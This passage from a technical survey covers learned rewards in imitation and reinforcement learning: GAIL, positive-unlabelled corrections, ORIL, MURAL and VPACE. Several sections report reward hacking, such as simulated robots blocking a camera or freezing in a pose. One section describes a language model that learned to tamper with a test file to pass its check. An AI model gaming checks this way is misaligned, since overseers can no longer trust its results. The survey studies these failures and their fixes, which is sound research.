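| Policy episodes with wrong instructions | 91.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Expert episodes with wrong instructions | 91.0% | 97.9% | 53.1% |
| Expert episodes, plus a GAIL discriminator that ignores the instruction | 37.6% | 83.3% | 78.5% |
| Expert episodes, plus the finished-episode detector | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

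With the full set, the expert-only discriminator fell to 53.1 per cent, far below plain GAIL. Żołna and colleagues attribute this to exploitation. The policy seems to have found episodes that a discriminator trained only on expert behaviour scored too highly. For the average to be this low, at least two of the three runs must have ended below 80 per cent, so a single unlucky run can't explain it. But the paper doesn't explain why performance fell so far with the most demonstrations, when the same discriminator had reached 97.9 per cent with an eighth of them.

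Adding a GAIL discriminator to penalise unusual behaviour raised success from 53.1 to 78.5 per cent with the full set, where the policy was probably exploiting the learned reward. With the smallest set, where the reward was already working, the same penalty cut success from 91.0 to 37.6 per cent.

The finished-episode detector restored the full-set result to 99.6 per cent without any policy data. The evidence for using policy data comes instead from comparing the second and third rows, which differ only in whose episodes are paired with the wrong instructions. On PutNextLocal, the policy's episodes gave much better results only with the full set. On PickupLoc, they gave better results at every size, by 5 to 17 percentage points, and were still about 3 points better when the detector was added to both. Policy data are therefore useful when labelled correctly, and most of GAIL's problems came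 from labelling all of them as failures.

### From grid worlds to robots

BabyAI made these remedies unusually easy to apply. Fake conditioning needs a task with many instructions, so for GoToRedBall, which has only one, the researchers had to train the agent on all of GoToLocal and then test it on that one instruction. The results also depended on a "done" action, which they had added to the end of every demonstration so that the agent could learn to end its own episodes. Without it, success on PutNextLocal with an eighth of the demonstrations fell from 99.6 to 15.9 per cent.

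The underlying problem could be worse on a robot, because camera images contain many more irrelevant details than a small grid and robot experiments often have far fewer examples. Singh and colleagues, for instance, used 80 success images per task. Yet their robot learned to drape a cloth in every trial even though all its visited states were used as negatives, so false negatives don't always prevent success, at least in a training run of a few hours.

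More recent robotics papers report the same kind of shortcut, though they don't measure how much mislabelled successes contribute to it. The survey *Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (2025) describes TRAIL, a method that constrains the discriminator to keep it from focusing on irrelevant features such as visual distractors. For legged robots, *PDM* (2026) reports that discriminators often rely on features that don't matter for tracking a reference motion, and that an overly strong discriminator gives the policy rewards so small that noise can hide them.

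*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested GAIL on a game in which a peg strikes a ball. The discriminator's accuracy of 55 to 60 per cent looked healthy, but the agent drifted passively towards the centre and played poorly. The expert's actions stayed within 0.2 metres per second and the agent's ranged up to 1.0, so the discriminator may have separated them by speed alone. Since the agent rarely played well, few of the negative examples it supplied can have been real successes. A discriminator can evidently learn an irrelevant feature even without false negatives.

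Some current robot systems avoid labelling every state the policy visits as a failure. In *PAKT* (2026), a person presses a button while the robot is in a successful state, which yields about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a half-inserted part. The classifier then stays fixed while the policy trains. It therefore never penalises a successful state just because the policy reached it, but it also can't adapt to new exploits.

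In *CriticHack* (2026), training policies for a drawer task on either of two existing, fixed visual reward models increased both successes and failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object. Training on the simulator's true reward raised success at least as much and left the wrong-object failures unchanged.

### Recent measurements in language models

The closest recent measurements come from language models that learn from example answers. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) began with a critic that labelled each answer "expert" or "policy". As the policy approached the expert, the critic's labels became close to random and its rewards became noisy. They addressed this by showing the critic both answers to a question and allowing it to choose a tie, which gave each side a partial reward. After about 150 training steps, the critic chose a tie roughly 70 per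 cent of the time.

On a set of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3 per cent accuracy with the full method, 38.6 without the tie and 36.9 without the paired comparison. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of the tie alone could be due to chance. Removing the store of past answers reduced accuracy the most, to 35.4 per cent. Without it, the policy could exploit the critic by cycling through strategies that had worked before.

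In some tasks, the blanket label seems to do no harm. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to multiply four-digit numbers, with a second language model as the discriminator. They labelled every answer from the policy as negative, including the correct ones. The policy still reached 94.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.8 per cent for training on exact correctness, while the discriminator's accuracy fell to about chance. Each multiplication has only one right answer, so the discriminator cannot tell a correct answer from the policy apart from the reference. This matches the harmless case in the calculation above, where D for a success settles at 0.5 and errors still score lower.

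They also tried Countdown-Code, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and several expressions may be correct. The discriminator could still tell the sources apart at the end of training. The policy reached 71.8 per cent with a 1.7-billion-parameter discriminator and 87.8 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one, slightly above the 85.8 per cent it reached with exact correctness as the reward. False negatives may explain part of the shortfall with the smaller discriminator, but it could also just be worse at arithmetic. Removing the correct answers from the negatives, as oracle filtering does, would separate the two explanations.

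Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, found the familiar shortcuts in open-ended tasks. A discriminator that compared whole human-written stories with the model's relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories varied widely during training. When a discriminator was the only reward for fixing bugs in code, the model learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its fixes were not correct more often.

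To fix this, they multiplied the discriminator's output by the result of an automatic check, so an answer that fails the check gets zero reward. A correct answer may lose some reward for looking unlike a person's, but it never gets less than one that fails.

The discriminator in turn helped when the check was flawed. In a version of Countdown-Code that let the model edit the test file, the policy trained on the check alone learned to tamper with the test. Even with a KL penalty, more than 96 per cent of its answers were hacks. With the discriminator, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1 per cent, while true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. This worked even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same hack. However, the method needed a check that most correct answers would pass, and many robot tasks have no such check.

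## Treating visited states as unlabelled instead of negative: PURL

When no automatic check is available, designers can still avoid labelling successes as failures by leaving the policy's visited states unlabelled. Xu and Denil tried this in 2019 with positive-unlabelled reward learning (PURL). They treated the visited states as a mixture of successes and failures and assumed a value for the share of successes, called the positive class prior η. They compared three versions of the same learned reward: with no penalty, with a blanket penalty on visited states, and with a penalty corrected for η.

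### Estimating the loss on failures without labelled failures

If every state had a correct label, the discriminator's training loss would be

η E_success[−log D(s)] + (1 − η) E_failure[−log(1 − D(s))].

The first term is large when successes get low scores, and the second when failures get high ones. The demonstrations supply the successes. Nobody has picked out the failures, but the average over all the policy's states is a weighted average over its two parts:

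E_policy[−log(1 − D)] = η E_success[−log(1 − D)] + (1 − η) E_failure[−log(1 − D)].

Moving the success part to the other side gives the missing failure term as a difference between two averages that the designers can compute. The positive-unlabelled risk is then

η E_demo[−log D] + E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η E_demo[−log(1 − D)].

The middle term labels every visited state a failure, as GAIL does. The last term subtracts the loss that the policy's successes added to the middle one. (The 2019 version misprints this loss when restating it for GAIL, and Xu and Denil corrected it in their 2020 conference paper.)

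The subtraction works only if the discriminator scores the policy's successes like the demonstrations. Suppose half the policy's states are successes, so η = 0.5, and compare two discriminators. The first gives 0.9 to every success and 0.1 to every failure. The second has memorised the demonstrations, and gives them 0.9 and everything from the policy 0.1. With rounded figures:

| Part of the risk | Recognises success | Recognises demonstrations |
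|---|---|---|
| Policy's states, labelled failures | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| Minus η × demonstrations, labelled failures | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| Estimated failure term | 0.05 | −1.05 |
| Plus η × demonstrations, labelled successes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.11 | −0.99 |

The memorising discriminator gets the lower total, although it is useless as a reward. Its failure term is also impossible, since a loss on real failures cannot be negative. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, identified this as a reason why flexible networks overfit, and they put a floor under the estimate:

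η E_demo[−log D] + max(−β, E_policy[−log(1 − D)] − η E_demo[−log(1 − D)]).

The tolerance β, often zero, allows for noise in small batches. With β = 0, the memorising discriminator's total rises to 0.05, which is still below 0.11, so the floor alone would not reverse the ranking. The training rule also pushes the estimate back up in the next step whenever it drops below −β, which raises the scores of the policy's states and lowers those of the demonstrations.

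Kiryo and colleagues tested the floor by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. Without the floor, the training loss went negative and the loss on new digits rose. With the floor, the loss on new digits ended lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits.

### Which successes the correction protects

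With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the positive-unlabelled risk has its minimum at

D(s) = η p_data(s) / p_policy(s),

with a maximum of 1. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, proved an equivalent formula for image generators.

In the harmless case from the previous section, the policy's successes look exactly like the expert's, and GAIL's score for a success fell from 0.99 to 0.5 as the policy improved. With the right prior, the corrected score stays at 1, because p_policy at a success equals η times p_data.

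The correction does not, however, separate the exploit from the unfamiliar success in the opening section's three-state table. Both had p_data = 0.001 and p_policy = 0.5, so with η = 0.5 both now score 0.001. The derivation assumes that the policy's successes follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, and a new kind of success breaks that assumption. The correction therefore protects only successes that resemble known ones.

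In a real network, η sets only roughly how many of the policy's states should count as successes. Xu and Denil point out that which states count depends on how the network generalises. States from an exploit could be among them if they look enough like success.

### A gate on a supervised reward

PURL can also protect an ordinary reward model, one that predicts numerical scores from annotated states. Xu and Denil left the reward model r as it was and multiplied it by a gate:

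r_gated(s) = r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The discriminator's positive examples are now the states the reward model was trained on, whether the robot did well or badly in them. The policy's states are again unlabelled. D therefore estimates whether a state is close enough to the annotated data for the reward model to be reliable. A failure that resembles the annotated data passes the gate and keeps its low reward, while an unfamiliar state gets zero reward, however highly the reward model rates it. The learned reward must be non-negative. Otherwise, a state the gate blocks could receive more reward than one it lets through.

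The prior also changes meaning and is now the share of visited states on which the reward model can be trusted. This share does not necessarily rise as the policy becomes more skilled, because it falls if the policy moves away from the annotated data.

Xu and Denil tested the gate on three simulated tasks, with five trials of each:

- **Walker:** make a two-legged figure walk forward.
- **Lifting:** pick up a banana-shaped object from a tray with a robot arm.
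- **Stacking:** put a red block on a blue one with the same arm.

The reward models received only camera images, while the policies received exact positions and joint angles, which made learning easier. The annotations came from the true reward on 50 episodes for walker and lifting and 200 for stacking. These episodes ranged from an untrained policy's random movements to an expert's behaviour.

The policy hacked the plain reward model differently in each task. In walker, the figure held a walking pose without moving. In lifting, the arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view and dropped the object, and the predicted reward stayed high. In stacking, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

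When the researchers scored the same behaviour with the corrected gate, the reward dropped to zero once the walker stopped. In the lifting task, the reward fell as soon as the gripper left the frame. The gate responded to the unfamiliar image, so an arm holding the banana safely just outside the frame would presumably lose reward too.

### How the gates compared

In walker, performance with the plain reward levelled off soon after training began. Using the lowest prediction from an ensemble of reward models, a form of pessimism that comes up again with language models, worked better at first. The policy then deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the states it had reached. Every version with a gate performed well, including one whose discriminator labelled all visited states as negatives.

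The two gates performed differently on the harder tasks. In lifting, the policy trained with the blanket gate improved a little and then declined, ending about where the policy trained on the plain reward did. The plain reward failed because it was much too high, and the blanket gate failed because it made the reward much too low. The policy trained with the corrected gate did about as well as one trained on the true reward. In stacking, both policies made similar early progress, but the one with the blanket gate then stalled and got worse, while the one with the corrected gate reached the best possible performance.

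The floor mattered as well. A positive-unlabelled gate without it did no better than the other baselines in lifting.

These results are good evidence that the correction can stop reward hacking without suppressing successful behaviour similar to that in the annotated episodes. They provide little evidence about whether it would suppress other successful behaviour, because the annotated episodes included expert behaviour and a policy could solve each task without leaving the region they covered. For the same reason, the results cannot show how much the gate would slow exploration if the annotations came only from poor attempts.

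In one further test, on lifting, the researchers did make the policy's surroundings slightly unfamiliar by replacing the other objects in the tray, 5-centimetre cubes, with longer blocks. A discriminator could then separate the annotated data from the policy's data by the blocks alone. The corrected gate kept almost all of its performance and again beat the blanket gate, so it can tolerate at least one irrelevant difference that is present in every image.

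### The same correction in GAIL

Xu and Denil also applied the correction to imitation, where it is usually called PUGAIL. All versions nearly matched the expert in walker. In lifting, GAIL learned nothing until the researchers randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured its images to make memorising harder. PUGAIL with the floor, given the same altered images, learned faster and came close to the expert. In stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit at about 10 million steps. PUGAIL did much better at its peak but did not match the expert.

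To check for memorisation, they tested the lifting discriminators on expert episodes held out of training. GAIL's discriminator kept classifying its training demonstrations as successes but gradually came to reject the held-out ones. PUGAIL's accepted both throughout, and both discriminators rejected a separate set of failures. This is direct evidence of the overfitting that was inferred from success rates in the BabyAI experiments.

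In the 2020 paper, PUGAIL's performance in the two arm tasks tends to level off and eventually decline, so the correction delays overfitting without eliminating it. Xu and Denil suspected that the changing data was responsible, because Kiryo and colleagues' method assumes a fixed dataset and a known prior, whereas a policy in training keeps changing the mixture.

### Choosing the prior

In all these experiments, η stayed constant during training. Xu and Denil chose it separately for each task, using 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 for imitation in walker, lifting and stacking, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 for the gate. They found these values by trying several, which requires some way to tell which policy is really better, and designers who have only a learned reward may not have one. The choice of η is an assumption that affects the results, although the paper describes PURL as needing no additional assumptions.

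In lifting, PUGAIL's discriminator classified everything as a failure when the prior was low and as a success when it was high. With a prior of 0.5, it classified both successes and failures correctly, and the policy performed best. The best prior for the gate was also 0.5.

The formulas show why no constant η can be right throughout training. Suppose η is 0.5 and only a tenth of the policy's states are successes. If the discriminator gives every success 0.9, the failure estimate stays above zero only if failures score about 0.64 on average, so the floor can push failures' scores above 0.5 early in training. Once nine tenths of the states are successes, the ideal score for a success is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and as the share of successes grows it falls towards 0.5, where GAIL also ends.

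The replay buffer reduces the mismatch because it holds old failures alongside recent successes, so its share of successes rises more slowly than the policy's current success rate. In lifting, PUGAIL's discriminator classified more and more of the buffer as successful, and the proportion ended close to η. The training loss itself pushes the proportion towards η, so the agreement does not show that half the states really were successes, although Xu and Denil present it as a sign of accuracy.

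As remedies, Xu and Denil proposed raising η on a schedule during training or keeping a running estimate of it from the data. In 2017, Kiryo and colleagues had already cited several methods for estimating a prior from positive and unlabelled examples, but Xu and Denil left using them inside a reinforcement-learning loop to future work.

Guo and colleagues tested schedules on image generators, whose output also improves during training. They generated pictures of cats and measured how far the pictures' statistics were from those of real photographs. Two schedules raised the prior to 0.7, one gradually from 0.1 and the other in quick steps from 0.3. The quick schedule had the worst average result. A constant 0.3 was stable and competitive with both schedules. A constant 0.5 was worst at the beginning, when few generated images were good, and best at the end, but its results fluctuated. Each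 setting apparently had a single run, and a policy's data may behave differently. Still, raising the prior evidently does not always help, even when the true share of good samples rises.

In a large 2021 comparison, Orsini and colleagues tested PUGAIL among several ways to keep a discriminator from overfitting. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, did best overall. None of the methods helped much on the four easiest tasks. PUGAIL did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations, which were opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. Human behaviour has more quirks for a discriminator to memorise than a trained policy's behaviour, which may explain the difference, though two tasks are limited evidence.

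PUGAIL was also sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate, and worked best when that rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A prior of 0.7 did well on most tasks. An unbounded form of the loss did much better than the bounded one on the hand tasks but worse on the walking and running tasks, so bounding the loss may not always help.

### Unlabelled data from a fixed dataset: ORIL

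The problem of a moving prior disappears if the unlabelled data never change. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applies the positive-unlabelled loss to such a fixed dataset. Its method, ORIL (offline reinforced imitation learning), starts from a few demonstrations and a large store of past robot episodes of unknown quality. It trains a reward model to separate the two, uses that model to score every stored state, and trains a policy on the scored data without collecting new episodes. The policy copies a stored action only if a learned value function assigns it a higher value than the policy's own choice.

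The reward model could memorise the episodes it later scores. To limit this, the researchers trained it on only half of the unlabelled episodes. They set η to 0.5 for every task.

They compared several rewards on four tasks with a simulated arm, each with 8,000 stored episodes. The average returns over three runs for two of the tasks were:

| Reward | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels: demonstrations 1, everything else 0 | 58 | 208 |
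| Reward model, unlabelled states as failures | 173 | 232 |
| Reward model, positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The fixed labels show how a completely overfitted reward model would behave, since they give zero reward to every success outside the demonstrations. Training a reward model recovers much of the lost performance, even when every visited state is labelled negative, because the network generalises from the demonstrations to similar states. The positive-unlabelled loss adds another 24 per cent on Slide and 11 per cent on Stack Banana. Removing it lowered performance on three of the four tasks.

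It is hard to say how wrong the prior of 0.5 was, because the paper's figures for the success rate seem inconsistent. The paper puts successes at about a quarter of the episodes, but it also reports choosing each success as a demonstration with probability 1/16, which yielded 298 demonstrations for Stack Banana. That implies about 4,800 successes, or 60 per cent of episodes.

Tests on a standard set of simulated control tasks are clearer on this point. The researchers counted only the top fifth of episodes as successes, so fewer than 20 per cent of the unlabelled episodes qualified. ORIL with η = 0.5 was still best or joint best on eight of nine tasks. On four of them, the researchers doubled the dataset by adding poor episodes, which made the prior even less accurate. ORIL's score rose by 10 per cent on one task, barely changed on another, and fell by 13 and 27 per cent on the other two.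 The added episodes also gave the policy worse actions to copy, so the prior may not have caused the declines.

### When the demonstrations include failures

PURL and ORIL no longer assume that every visited state is a failure, but they still assume that every demonstration is a success. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) tested PUGAIL on mixtures of good and poor demonstrations in simulated walking and running tasks. PUGAIL did about as well as GAIL, and sometimes worse, because both methods reward the policy for imitating the poor demonstrations.

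Their own method, UID, instead treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and assumes that a share α of them resembles what the policy currently does. Early in training, that share consists of the poor demonstrations, so the discriminator steers the policy towards the better ones. UID clearly outperformed GAIL on most mixtures. On a simulated assembly task with ten human demonstrations, only three of them good, it did better than the four methods they compared it with.

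The share still had to be set by hand. Wang and colleagues tried several values, including one based on the real proportion of good demonstrations, and 0.7 worked best in most cases. They concluded that α is best tuned like any other setting. The priors in PURL and ORIL also seem to act more as a control on how strongly the discriminator penalises visited states than as an estimate of how many of those states are successes.

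## Preserving exploration with an uncertainty prior: MURAL

PURL's correction protects successes that the policy has already reached. On a hard task, a policy may run for thousands of episodes before its first success, and until then even correct failure labels can stop it from learning. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in classifiers trained as in VICE, with the policy's own states as negatives. A classifier that fits its data well can give almost zero reward everywhere outside the success examples, so the reward doesn't guide the policy towards them.

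### Why a well-fitted classifier gives no direction

The MURAL paper illustrates the problem with a two-dimensional maze. The agent starts in the top left corner and must follow a zigzag corridor to the success examples in the bottom right. Early in training, it has visited only the first stretch of corridor. A neural network can separate those states from the examples perfectly, and its boundary may fall anywhere in the unexplored space between them. Every visited state then scores close to zero, so moving along the corridor earns no more than standing still. These scores are correct, since none of the visited states is a success, but the agent needs a reward that distinguishes failures on the way to a success from other failures, and the labels don't contain that information.

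Developers often respond with regularisation, such as weight decay (which keeps the network's weights small) or mixup (which trains it on blends of examples), so that the score rises smoothly towards the goal. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), the researchers' summary of their work, explains why this fails in the maze. The smoothed score depends on how close a state is to the goal on the map, so a spot just behind the last wall gets a high reward even though it is a long way from the goal by the corridor, and the agent settles there. Retraining would normally lower the score of a state that the policy keeps visiting, but the regularisation probably prevents this because it also limits how sharply the score can change between the wall and the goal.

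### Fitting the classifier twice for each state

MURAL replaces the ordinary classifier with conditional normalised maximum likelihood, or CNML. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. CNML also measures how easily the classifier could accept either label for the state in question:

1. Start with the success examples, labelled 1, and the policy's visited states, labelled 0.
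2. Add the queried state s as a success, refit the classifier, and record p₁, the probability of success that it now gives to s.
3. Take that copy out, add s as a failure, refit, and record p₀, the probability of failure that it now gives to s.
4. Normalise the two results to get the reward, r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If s lies among hundreds of visited states, one extra success label barely changes the fit, so p₁ is small, p₀ is close to 1, and the reward is close to 0. If s is far from all the data, the classifier can fit either label, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the reward is about 1/2.

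The exact reward is easy to derive when the classifier has a separate parameter for each state, so that nothing it learns about one state affects another. Suppose s appears g times among the success examples and n times among the visits labelled as failures. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives it a success probability of g/(g + n). Adding one success or one failure gives

p₁ = (g + 1)/(g + n + 1) and p₀ = (n + 1)/(g + n + 1).

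These add up to (g + n + 2)/(g + n + 1), and dividing p₁ by that sum leaves

r(s) = (g + 1)/(g + n + 2).

| Visits labelled as failures | Maximum likelihood, g = 0 | CNML, g = 0 | Maximum likelihood, g = 8 | CNML, g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A state with no success example gets a reward of 1/(n + 2), which is 1/2 before any visit and 1/10 after eight, whereas maximum likelihood gives 0 after one. Li and colleagues point out that this makes CNML a version of count-based exploration, a standard technique that gives an agent more reward for states it has seldom visited. With more data, CNML and maximum likelihood converge on g/(g + n), which has the same form as the optimal discriminator in the opening section. The prior therefore matters only where data are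 scarce, and a success state still loses reward as the policy visits it more often.

The formula simplifies the algorithm, which first samples equal numbers of success examples and visited states, then fits to that sample. In the experiments the sample had 2,048 points, so about 1,024 came from the replay buffer. A state's reward therefore depends on its share of the buffer. Eight visits among 100,000 stored states would appear in the sample 0.08 times on average, and the reward would stay near 1/2. For the reward to fall to 1/10, the state would have to make up about 0.8 per cent of the buffer. A real network also generalises, so visits to one state lower the reward of its neighbours, and success examples raise the reward of states that resemble them.

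### Optimism about unfamiliar states

CNML gives a moderate reward to states where its predictions are most uncertain, and that reward decreases as the policy visits them. This encourages the policy to explore states that a pessimistic penalty would steer it away from.

The drawback is that the policy tries an exploit before the classifier suppresses it. In a simulator this wastes some episodes, but on a real robot a single attempt could break something. The classifier also suppresses unfamiliar successes. If a real success and an exploit are both missing from the success examples, the classifier gives each a success probability of 1/2 at first and 1/10 after eight visits. CNML delays the false negative, which gives the policy time to pass through unfamiliar states on its way to a known success, but it can't distinguish an unfamiliar success from an exploit.

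Li and colleagues used a double-sided maze to test what happens when the goal examples leave out some successful states. The agent started in the middle, with five goal examples on the far left. The right side had five rewarded regions that were closer to the start but missing from the examples. VICE went left and got stuck. MURAL also went left at first but kept exploring in both directions, found the regions on the right and then concentrated on them. According to the formula, its preference for those regions should have faded. It probably lasted because the agent in this test could apparently observe the true reward on arrival.

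### One gradient step in place of two refits

Refitting a network twice for every state is very slow. MURAL shortens the work with meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new problems. It turns each sampled state into two practice problems, one with the label "success" and one with "failure". It then searches for starting weights from which a single gradient step comes close to the fully refitted classifier. The times below are for one graphics card, and Li and colleagues extrapolated the epoch times for full CNML:

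| | Ordinary classifier | Full CNML | CNML with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one state in the maze | 0.0004 s | 15.2 s | 0.009 s |
| One epoch (1,000 steps), maze | 24 s | 4 h 14 min | 39 s |
| One epoch, lifting a ball with an arm | 20 s | 5 h 45 min | 41 s |

With this shortcut, one added point can easily have too little effect among 2,048, so the algorithm includes it in every training batch, at a reduced weight. It also gives nearby states more influence than distant ones. For each task, the researchers separately tuned how quickly that influence falls with distance, so the reach of the uncertainty estimate is partly a design choice.

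### What the experiments found

The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, with 150 success examples for each and five runs per method. Two tasks were mazes. In three, a robot arm pushed a puck, opened a door or lifted a ball. In the last two, a four-legged robot crossed a maze and a robotic hand moved an object. MURAL outperformed the earlier goal-reaching and exploration methods on all seven, and matched or outperformed a hand-made reward based on straight-line distance to the goal.

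The most useful baseline was VICE with an exploration bonus, which used exact visit counts in the mazes and random network distillation (RND) on the arm. RND is a prediction-error bonus of the kind that Yu and colleagues later turned into a penalty. MURAL did better than this baseline, so exploration alone doesn't explain its advantage. MURAL had also covered only about 70 per cent of the state space by the end of training, and it favoured states that brought it closer to the success examples.

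The ablations support the same reading:

- **No success examples in the CNML classifier.** The researchers trained it on visited states only and added its output to an ordinary classifier's reward. Performance was poor, so the two kinds of data have to be in the same model.
- **No meta-training.** A single gradient step from ordinary starting weights did much worse.
- **Shuffled coordinates.** They divided the zigzag maze into a 16-by-16 grid and scrambled the coordinates, so that neighbouring cells no longer looked alike. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, as the visit-count formula would predict, while VICE failed. MURAL did better with the original coordinates, where it could generalise.

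These results are good evidence on exploration but weak evidence on reward hacking. The classifiers received exact positions, so the policy could not exploit them by blocking a camera with the gripper. The researchers did not measure how often the classifiers scored a failure as a success, and they left tests on real robots to future work.

### Choosing goals at the edge of what is known

*Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) later used CNML's uncertainty to set intermediate goals. Its method sends the agent to states that score near 1/2, which should lie at the frontier of what the agent has explored. But numerical errors sometimes made states near the start, or at the edges of explored areas, look uncertain, so the method also favours goals that take many steps to reach.

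*Diversify & Conquer* (2023), by the same three researchers, drops meta-learning. It gives one network several output heads and trains them to agree on labelled states and disagree elsewhere. With two heads, the outputs average about 0 for a visited state, about 1 for a success example, and about 0.5 for an unexplored state, where one head predicts success and the other failure. Computing this average takes one pass through the network and no gradient step. The method did best in six simulated environments with goals in several places, but it requires knowing the bounds of the state space and is hard to apply to images.

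### Capping values: VPACE

Exploration can also come from outside the reward. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave a robot arm examples of simple auxiliary tasks (reach, grasp, lift and release) as well as of the main task. Each task has its own policy. During an episode, a scheduler switches between the policies, and all of them learn from the pooled experience.

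SQIL's reward is as overconfident as possible because it gives success examples a fixed high label and everything the policy does a fixed low one. The agent can still learn because it also trains a value function Q, its estimate of future reward, and high values spread backwards from the success examples to the states that lead to them.

But those estimates can run away. The training target for one state uses the estimated value of the next, so errors feed on themselves, and the varied experience made this worse. In the block tasks, the agent came to value unfamiliar states more than success itself. It would hold both blocks at once, or nearly insert the wrong one, and stay there. This is exploitation of an overrated value, although the reward labels never changed. The remedy, VPACE, adds a penalty to the value function's training loss:

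λ E[ max(Q(s, a) − Q_success, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q(s, a), 0)² ].

Q_success is the average value of the success examples, and Q_min is the lowest possible return. The penalty is zero for any value between the two, so an unfamiliar state is penalised only if the agent values it above Q_success. This allows the agent to explore, but it also allows an exploit to be valued as highly as a success, though no higher.

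VPACE learned faster than the earlier example-based methods across 19 simulated tasks and two real ones. Without the penalty, performance on the block tasks got worse as training continued. The penalty made no difference on the simpler arm and hand tasks. With 50 examples per task, a real arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL alone learned neither. Two broader penalties on the value function, one on all large values and one on unfamiliar actions, produced no successes. Changing λ from 10 to 1 or 100 had no effect.

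Adding RND to SQIL did not help either, and Ablett and colleagues suspect that the bonus drew the agent away from the task. MURAL's comparison with VICE plus a bonus gave similar evidence. *Learning to Solve Tasks with Exploring Prior Behaviours* (2023) argues that unguided curiosity covers unpromising areas, though its method combines a curiosity reward with a classifier.

The ranking of example-based methods isn't settled. Google's *Recursive Classification* (2021) reported that a classifier of future success solved a hammering task more reliably than VICE, ORIL, PURL or SQIL, but SQIL almost always beat that classifier in the tests by Ablett and colleagues.

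### Exploring without failure labels

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave an agent a single example of the goal state and no reward. Without labelling any state a failure, the agent trains a critic to distinguish the states that followed an action from states drawn at random from its experience, and the policy chooses the actions that the critic links most closely to the goal. On three robot-arm tasks, a random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes. The agent's first success came after an average of 3,197 trials at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins and 15,895 at inserting a peg. It explored less once it could reach the goal reliably.

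Liu and colleagues expected the method to explore badly and could not fully explain why it didn't. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the learned representations act as an implicit reward that favours exploration until the agent reaches the goal and exploitation afterwards.

### Progress rewards from labelled episodes

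Current robot systems don't always use the reward to guide exploration. *PAKT* gives a reward of 1 when its classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. This threshold would also turn CNML's 1/2 for an unvisited state into 0. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that dense feedback can help exploration, but any source of it may add errors that a policy can exploit.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, built a dense reward from episodes whose outcome is known. Successful episodes join the positives, only failed ones become negatives, and a discriminator learns to separate them. The reward is

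r(s, a) = outcome + λ clip(log(w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a))),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the frequencies of a state-action pair in successful and failed episodes, and clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β. An intermediate state on a successful route now earns a positive reward, which is the information missing from MURAL's maze. They proved that, in a deterministic environment with exact counts, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the true outcome.

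On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, success rates passed 80 per cent. On three harder tasks, the method reached about 90 per cent, while the alternatives, including RND and a GAIL-style reward, did not improve the policy. The GAIL-style version used only the initial successes as positives and labelled every new episode a failure. In a separate test, the researchers mixed successful episodes into the negatives, and the agent learned more slowly as they added more.

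The method needs every episode to be labelled a success or failure, and a policy that already succeeds sometimes. In the theoretical version, a state-action pair that appears in no past episode gets −β, the lowest possible bonus, so the method is pessimistic exactly where CNML is optimistic. When Tsao and colleagues trained a policy from scratch with 200 demonstrations, it performed essentially the same as GAIL. They think this is because both discriminators train on nearly the same negatives when the policy never succeeds.

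## Lowering progress rewards learned from video: Rank2Reward, PROGRESSOR and ProgAgent

Tsao and colleagues built their dense reward from episodes with known outcomes. A dense reward is easier to get from expert videos, because a frame near the end of a successful video usually shows more progress than one near the start. A network learns to estimate from images alone how far along the task a frame is, and its estimate serves as a progress reward. This method doesn't require records of the expert's actions, and because the reward rises gradually, it can guide a robot that has never succeeded.

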